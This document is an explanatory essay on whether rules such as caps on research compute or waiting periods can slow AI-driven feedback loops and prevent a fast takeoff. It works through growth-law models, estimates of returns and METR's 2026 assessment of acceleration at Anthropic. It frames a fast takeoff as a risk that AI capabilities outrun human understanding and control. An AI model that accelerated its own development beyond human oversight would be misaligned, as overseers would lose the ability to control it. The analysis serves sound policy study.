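# Whether regulation can curtail AI feedback loops enough to prevent a fast takeoff

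## The feedback loops in AI development and the meaning of a fast takeoff

A feedback loop is a process whose output raises its own input. In AI development, the output is better AI, which speeds up the work of building the next system. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI already writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. If such loops become strong enough, AI could go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within months or a few years, which researchers call a fast takeoff or an intelligence explosion. Rules on how companies develop AI might weaken the loops and so delay, slow or prevent a fast takeoff.

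The idea of a feedback loop in AI development goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed every human at such work could design an even better machine, so it would be, in Good's words, "the last invention that man need ever make". Good had a single loop in mind, which *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits into three, according to whether AI improves software, improves chip design or increases the number of chips. Money makes a fourth loop. The four differ most in how long one cycle takes, which matters to regulators because a loop that repeats in weeks leaves very little time to notice trouble and respond.

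### Software: a loop that runs on existing chips

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. In the software loop, its AI agents propose changes to training algorithms, write the code for experiments, and generate or filter training data. The developer builds whatever works in the experiments into the next model, then uses that model in further research. The software loop is also called the "automation loop" because AI takes over the research itself.

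The longest wait is for training, which takes about three months for a new frontier model, according to Davidson and colleagues. Developers can improve a finished model much faster through post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run. A more efficient way of running a model helps even sooner, because the same chips can then run more copies of it.

Many researchers take this loop seriously because a developer could run so many copies of a model. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just finished training has enough chips to run a huge workforce of copies. In a sample calculation reproduced by the blog Astral Codex Ten, training takes 10^32 arithmetic operations over four months, one copy needs 10^16 operations a second, and the developer sets aside a tenth of its training chips for software research. Those chips could run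 about 100 million copies, each as productive as a human researcher. Even if doubling the efficiency of AI software took 4 million researcher-years by then, the copies could do it in weeks, though the estimate used in the calculation is a month.

Those inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without duplicating each other's work or waiting for chips to run experiments. Chan and colleagues' more recent estimate is smaller. They estimate that once AI can do expert-level research for about what today's systems cost to run, one developer's current chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier developers now employ. Whether a workforce of that size would keep accelerating progress depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and on how much computing power,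 data and the length of training runs limit the research.

### Chips, factories and money

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Better chips give more computing power from the same factories, which yields better AI, which does more chip research. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but a few weeks' output adds little to the existing stock of chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about twelve months, because Nvidia's AI chip revenue has doubled about once a year. Improvements to ASML's machines take longer, since somebody has to build and install the new machines before printing starts.

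The chip production loop raises the quantity of chips. AI-controlled robots would mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, and AI trained on the extra chips would design better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect this loop to start last because it needs advanced robotics, where AI has improved relatively slowly. They expect the software loop to start first because the work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data themselves.

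The hardware loops also involve more countries. A takeoff driven by software alone would most likely happen in the United States, which has most AI chips and most frontier developers. Chip research and manufacturing depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well, so more governments could regulate part of these loops.

In the investment loop, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which funds more spending on computing power, which yields better AI. A fit by the forecasting group AI Futures Project shows the leading developer's annualised revenue growing about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one number. The index was rising by about 15 points a year in August 2026. The fit leaves out profit margins and the share of chips that serve customers, so it is a rough guide to what more capability would earn.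 A convincing promise of revenue can also raise money from investors before the revenue arrives.

The speed of this investment loop depends on what the money buys. A developer can rent or buy existing chips quickly, but that leaves fewer for others. Increasing the world's total stock requires factories to make more chips, and their delays slow the loop.

Inside a company, the software loop and the investment loop draw on the same chips. Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for training, experiments and the AI agents that improve future models. External inference is the computing power it uses to run models for customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that spends 64% of its computing power on research that advances capabilities and 19% on serving customers, with the rest going to safeguards, other research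 and idle machines. A law that moves chips from research compute to external inference slows the software loop, but it may also raise revenue, which would provide more money for chips.

### How to measure a takeoff

Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, provides a common unit for comparing the loops. A developer can double its effective compute by doubling its chips or by finding a way to get the same result with half the computation.

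Davidson built an early measure of takeoff speed on this quantity. In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do 100%. To estimate this, Davidson divided the gap in effective compute between the two systems by the yearly rate at which developers cross it. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson put the gap at about 3.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of roughly 3,000) and the rate at 1.3 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 20), which gives a takeoff of about three years. Aggressive inputs gave half a year and conservative ones 16 years. Davidson guessed that superintelligence would more likely than not follow within another twelve months.

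For regulation, the sources of that speed matter more than the total. Over the preceding decade, the effective compute of the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year, and on a logarithmic scale half of that growth came from higher spending. Davidson expected that during the takeoff, spending would supply less than a quarter of the growth and better algorithms about 60%. If these tentative figures are right, a limit on investment would slow growth most before a takeoff and much less during one.

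The framework's dates now look too late. Under Davidson's settings, AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks in about 2040. Davidson also guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten soon judged far too late. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. Updating the model for this moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

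That newer model follows AI research directly instead of counting tasks across the economy. Its forecasters mark the way with milestones:

| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a frontier developer's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace its human researchers too, with judgement about experiments as good as the best of theirs |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
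| Superintelligence | Surpass the best humans by about twice the margin that separates them from the median professional |

The first two milestones are defined by what a company could do without, so they are easier to recognise than one defined by a percentage of all cognitive tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026 they forecast that a company would probably reach this milestone in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

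What follows that milestone is much less certain. Some of the AI Futures Project's simulations run from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. In others the acceleration dies down, and superintelligence arrives only after computing power has grown. In August 2026 the forecasters began to simulate training runs explicitly, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely. They still leave automated chip research and production out of the model, which biases it toward slower takeoffs. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thinks that including chip automation would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

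In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast takeoff" to mean a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues now consider that very unlikely, because chips are limited and training takes months. The dispute today is whether takeoff would last months or years, so a rule that adds half a year could make a real difference.

### The 2026 letter, and three things a rule might achieve

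In July 2026, staff of the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made this a policy question with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the letter on 28 July, and the list of names later grew to 1,386, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun human ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone while its competitors carry on.

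The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

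Pacing means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability, without necessarily halting development. It can postpone a takeoff or lengthen it. Suppose that going from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI would take a year and a half at full speed, the example figure in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A rule that moved both milestones back by a year would give governments and safety researchers another year to prepare, but the takeoff would still last a year and a half. A rule that moved only the later milestone back, by a year and a half, would double the takeoff's length to three years. The AI Futures Project places more value on time late in the takeoff, because haste is riskier then and the AI systems of that stage could help with safety research.

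Most proposals would both delay a takeoff and stretch it out. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that applying such a rule to every model improvement from January 2027 would push back the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months. Roughly two months of the second figure is delay, and the remaining one and a half to three months is stretching. This split is approximate because Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. Larsen and Dean estimate that holding research compute to 15% of a company's total from January 2027 would gain about a year. They want governments to use the year to put something more durable in place, and don't present the limit as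 prevention.

To prevent a fast takeoff, a rule would have to stop the loops from reinforcing themselves at all, either by keeping AI from doing enough of the research or by keeping each round of improvement from helping the next enough to sustain the acceleration. A law that restrained only the software loop might not work permanently, because it would leave a slower route open. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that software and chip research together will be too weak to make progress accelerate, and that the acceleration will come later, once robots are building chip factories. In that scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and ends with effective compute doubling in months or less.

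## When AI-driven research accelerates, and what a limit changes

AI can help improve AI for years without progress getting any faster. Each advance gives a developer better automated researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next advance takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the researchers improve faster than the work grows.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an invented example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, two researchers need three months to write the next six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, so progress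 slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and a half, and every later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If this continued without limit, software would become infinitely efficient after eight months. Physical limits would prevent that, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

AI-driven research speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more. If it takes exactly twice as much, twice as many AI researchers finish it in the same time, so the growth rate stays constant.

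### The growth law

Economists describe this race with a growth law. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. Then:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

R is the research input at a given moment, and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel speeds up progress by only about 50%, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. At β = 0.25, each doubling of S slows progress by about 16% unless research input rises.

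While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, R rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Each improvement therefore speeds up the next if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

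The same r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains that when research input grows at a steady rate, software improves at r times that rate. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, before AI has taken over any of it.

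So far the law treats research as pure thinking. AI researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power without researchers has nothing worth running. A common way to include both is to split research input in two:

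R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L is human or artificial research labour, C is computing power for experiments, and α is the weight of labour. Better software increases L but does not change C. The growth rate is now proportional to S^(αλ−β), and progress accelerates only if αr exceeds 1. If labour and experiments have equal weight, α is 0.5 and r must exceed 2.

In this formula, abundant labour can partly make up for scarce experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general function that also covers easier and harder substitution, with this formula as the middle case. Researchers disagree about which case fits AI research.

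### Estimates of the returns

Forethought's estimates are for αr, the returns to research labour alone, so they can be compared directly with 1. They start from a study of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI, which found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

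None of these fields is frontier AI running on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adjusts the image recognition figure step by step:

| Step | Estimate of αr |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other work after training adds further gains | 4 |
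| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware with fresh easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software advances up to 2030 | 1.2 |

Two of these steps rest on some data, and the others are mostly judgement. For the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, small machine learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The drop from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. OpenAI held performance fixed and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI's analysis found that it doubled every nine months.

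The result depends on the upward steps. Applying only the downward ones to the original 1.4 would leave about 0.4, and the loop would die out. A sceptic could therefore accept Epoch AI's data and dispute only how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes that value, though Forethought gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware is 0.5 to 2, and Davidson and colleagues put the odds that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50%.

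### How fast and how far

Forethought estimated the size of a software-only explosion by simulating what happens after a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In the simulation, computing power stays constant and software progress immediately jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so at the median it would double about every 11 days.

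The evidence for that jump is thin. Five surveyed AI researchers expected such systems to speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought converts this to a tenfold speed-up of software by assuming that software supplies half of all progress. The growth law gives 15. Forethought chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easier improvements by then.

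The simulations give these odds:

| Progress at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT. Effective compute has recently grown about a thousandfold over that length of time. Allowing time to retrain each new model hardly changes the odds. Starting the simulation earlier, with AI taking over the research gradually, raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%.

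An explosion would end when software approached the best that any algorithm could do on the available chips. Forethought places that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researchers, and calls this a massive uncertainty. The lower part of the range comes from comparing AI training with how efficiently people learn. The rest comes from guesses about how much better than people an algorithm could learn.

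At Forethought's median values, most of the speed comes from the initial jump, and the loop adds little. With αr at 1.2, software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled, and returns would fall below 1 before then. With αr at 2.5, the pace would double after software had doubled five or six times.

A takeoff can therefore be fast even if the loop is too weak to accelerate progress. Eth and Davidson work through a case with returns of 0.7, in which software first doubles in a month and the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With returns of 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Although progress slows in the first case, software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year, so a regulator who knew only that returns were below 1 could not rule out a fast takeoff.

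### What a cut in research compute does

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers a simple formula for estimating the effect of a limit. Greenblatt assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI let everyone at a developer work four times as fast, with no extra chips for experiments, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast.

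The formula also works for cuts. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company uses 64% of its computing power for research that advances capabilities. If a law lowered that to 20%, the company would keep 20/64, or about 0.31, of its research compute. What follows illustrates how the formula behaves and is not a forecast.

If AI does all the research labour and the cut falls equally on AI agents and experiments, both inputs shrink to 0.31. The exponents add up to 1, so progress runs at about 31% of its former speed. If the cut falls only on experiments, progress runs at 0.31^0.45, or about 59%. Greenblatt considers quite different exponents somewhat plausible, and Forethought's median values give yet another answer:

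| Exponents for labour and compute | Speed if both shrink | Speed if only experiments shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's best guess: 0.55 and 0.45 | 31% | 59% |
| Greenblatt's labour-heavy alternative: 0.7 and 0.3 | 31% | 71% |
| Greenblatt's compute-heavy alternative: 0.3 and 0.7 | 31% | 44% |
| Forethought's medians: 0.3 and 0.3 | 50% | 71% |

Forethought's exponents sum to only 0.6 because they account for duplicated work. A company that loses two-thirds of its AI agents also loses some of that duplication. Greenblatt's labour term measures how fast researchers work, not how many there are, so the 31% probably overstates what a company would lose by running fewer agents.

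Which column applies depends on what the law counts toward the limit. Larsen and Dean include AI agents in research compute, so their limit would shrink both inputs. A law that counted only experiments would let the company run as many AI agents as it liked. Human staff also reduce the limit's effect for now, since a limit on chips doesn't affect their share of the labour.

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If training runs took a one-time cut in size and then kept growing at their old rate, slowing algorithmic progress to 31% of its previous rate would slow overall AI progress to about 54% of its previous rate. A slowdown to 59% in algorithmic progress would slow overall progress to about 73%.

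### Why a cut stretches a takeoff without breaking the loop

Writing out the growth law for fully automated research shows what a cut leaves alone. With C as computing power for experiments, Forethought derives:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(αλ−β) × C^(λ(1−α))

Because computing power (C) is a separate factor, a lasting drop in C reduces growth by the same fraction at every level of software, which lengthens every stage of the takeoff by the same proportion. If computing power is otherwise constant, a software takeoff that would have taken 18 months takes about 4.8 years at 31% of full speed, or 2.5 years at 59%.

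Whether progress accelerates depends on the exponent on S, which does not contain C. A company cut to a third of its chips therefore has the same αr as before. If αr was above 1 before the cut, progress still accelerates, but it starts at a slower rate.

The same law could slow progress briefly or permanently, depending on the returns to software research (r), and present evidence on r is not enough to tell which. With Forethought's exponents, cutting both inputs to 31% of their previous level halves the speed of progress. If r is 2.5, the loop would regain its original pace after five or six doublings of software. If r is 1.2, it would need about 20 doublings, but r would fall below 1 long before then, so the pace would never recover through software alone.

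### Why growth in computing power erodes a cap on its share

The 4.8-year figure is based on constant total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a cap limits research to a share of a company's compute, research compute can still grow with the total. A company that cut research from 64% to 20% of its compute would be back to its old amount of research compute once its total had grown 3.2-fold, which would take about 15 months at 2.6-fold annual growth.

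A fast-growing developer might regain its old amount of computing power sooner. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If its computing power grew as fast as its spending, Anthropic would be back to its old amount in about ten months under the same cap. Spending is an imperfect guide because the price of computing power also changes.

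The cap would still have some effect after that, since the company would have 3.2 times as much research compute without it. It would keep the company about 15 months behind on research compute, so under the growth law it could not delay the end of a takeoff by more than about 15 months, however long the takeoff would have been. For example, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months, with total computing power growing 2.6-fold a year, would take about two and a half years if both agents and experiments were cut to 0.31 of their uncapped levels, using Greenblatt's exponents. That is roughly half the 4.8 years in the case without growth. These figures are illustrations too, but Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a stricter 15% cap is similar, at a year's delay.

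A cap on the amount of research compute would avoid this erosion, because the cap would not rise as total compute grows. It matters most if αr is below 1, because software then cannot sustain its own growth and, over time, improves at a rate proportional to the growth of computing power. Stopping that growth would eventually bring software progress close to a halt, whereas a one-time cut in compute would slow it only temporarily.

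*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before AI's success rate falls to about half. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If that relation holds for frontier AI, software alone cannot produce an explosion, and limits on the growth of computing power would be much more effective than Forethought's median suggests. The evidence includes two families of openly available AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Both families date from before AI did much research, so they don't directly test what happens once it does.

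### What it would take to break the loop

To break the loop, a rule has to weaken the link between better software and more research. The most direct rule would bar new models from AI research. L would then stop rising with S, and progress would slow as the remaining ideas became harder to find.

A partial limit might be enough if returns are modest. Suppose people had to do part of the research and no amount of AI labour could fully replace them. At Forethought's median of 1.2, the loop would stop accelerating once the human part made up just over a sixth of the total weight of research labour. At returns of 2.5, it would have to make up 60%. This illustration extends the two-input formula to human and AI labour. People would be a bottleneck only if they did the work themselves rather than approving whatever the AI proposed.

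Regulators could also tighten a limit on research compute as software improved. At Forethought's median values, cutting the compute for both agents and experiments by about 6% with every doubling of software would hold the growth rate steady. If software doubled every 11 days, about 16% of the original research compute would be left after a year. At returns of 2.5, the cut would have to be about 19% per doubling. Returns fall as software nears its limits, so the cuts could become smaller later. A fixed waiting period would instead set a minimum time between one model and the next that it helps to build.

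Breaking the software loop would leave the hardware loops running. Davidson and colleagues estimate returns of around 4 for chip technology, and also expect returns above 1 for chip production. Twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, which by itself gives returns of exactly 1, and the robots would probably also improve robot technology, raising returns further. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the chance of accelerating alone is about 65% for the chip technology loop, 80% for chip production and 50% for software. Returns add up when loops run together, so the estimated chance rises to about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three.

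These odds are rough judgements and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. By these estimates, the faster a loop is, the less likely it is to accelerate by itself, and the software loop is the fastest of the three.

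## How fast the loops run in 2026, and what slows them without regulation

The most direct evidence on the software loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its research from the inside. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

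METR's team of about two and a half full-time people worked for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

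Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

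In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A regulator who relied on public models and company summaries would have learned of the speed-up late.

### Other measures of the pace

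METR also tracks the time horizon of frontier models, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew a little more than threefold a year. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

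Some of that change may come from how it was measured. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long people needed for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. A strengthening feedback loop would shorten the doubling time, but so would developers training their models harder on coding.

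An analysis by Epoch AI gives some reason to suspect the latter. Epoch found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems without external tools. That test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

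### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Faster progress is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI causes it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

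If AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Part of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends about equally on researchers and experiments, so the researchers' speed-up has to be roughly the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

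The figure of ten is uncertain. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall progress would double once researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast. Neither figure accounts for the extra chips a sensible company would buy for its faster researchers.

Tadepalli bases a reply to METR on that omission. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They then have K times as many ideas to test, so the company gains by giving them K times the computing power for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, software progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in that proportion attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute.

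This matters a lot for Cotra's estimate. If two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, as Greenblatt assumes, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. By the same formula, researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast if the chip supply stayed on its old trend, but only 2.5 times as fast if research compute rose in step with their speed.

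Tadepalli assumes that each extra chip costs the company as much as the last, which is doubtful if the company has to take chips away from paying customers. If the cost rises, the company adds less compute and AI accounts for more of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives Tadepalli's answer that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher METR interviewed, who reported being held up by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

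The two sides may be closer than the percentages suggest. Anthropic had a reason to buy the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, so METR could fairly credit AI with the whole effect. For regulation, though, it matters whether the extra chips were needed, because a government can limit the chips a company has much more easily than it can limit how useful AI is to the company's staff. If Tadepalli is right, a cap on research compute would hold back much of the acceleration that METR measured.

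Google DeepMind's account differs from Anthropic's. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. In November, The News International reported that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had said a few weeks after the October report that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

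Those statements are hard to reconcile, and neither came with an outside assessment like METR's. The companies may differ, or they may be describing similar events, with one crediting the compute and the other crediting the AI that made the compute worth buying. On present evidence, the loop is running in at least one frontier developer, and its effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to a tripling of the pace.

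### Whether scarce chips would stop the software loop

The number of automated AI researchers can grow faster than the supply of chips for their experiments. Sceptics of a software-driven takeoff therefore expect the loop to stall, with a million new researchers spending most of their time waiting for results.

Whether they are right depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Abundant labour can make up for scarce compute without limit if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits the pace of progress, however many researchers there are and however clever they become. The two-input formula behind Greenblatt's estimates has an elasticity of exactly 1.

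In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what companies bought. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by shifting heavily toward compute, then compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years.

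The first model counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that compute would not be a lasting obstacle. The second counts experiments close in size to the largest models of the day and gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

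The two models disagree because a unit of computation became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. AI models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. In the first model, they bought more compute because it had become cheaper and could substitute for labor. In the second, they spent more on compute because they could not do without frontier-sized experiments, even as the cost of each one rose.

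We cannot tell from the data which model is right. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Using the same ratio throughout is a particular problem for the second model, because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments by assumption.

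Elasticities from other industries provide a second estimate. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, and Epoch AI argued that a similar value would stop a software explosion early. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the maximum speed of software progress from such values. The last column below gives that maximum as a multiple of today's pace, with chips held constant and labour and compute equally important. The middle columns use the same formula for finite amounts of labour.

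| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 (close to manufacturing) | 2.4 | 5.5 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 316 | no ceiling |

Forethought thinks the lower rows fit AI research better. Economists estimated these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. A ceiling of six also seems too low to Forethought, because unlimited talent with the same chips could design better experiments, stop the failing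 ones early, run smaller ones, and tune every part of the software.

Its most interesting argument is that experiments, rather than chips, are the scarce input. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so software progress eases its own bottleneck. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of frontier models count, and that the compute these need grows with the models. Forethought replies that for ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier-sized experiments has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving.

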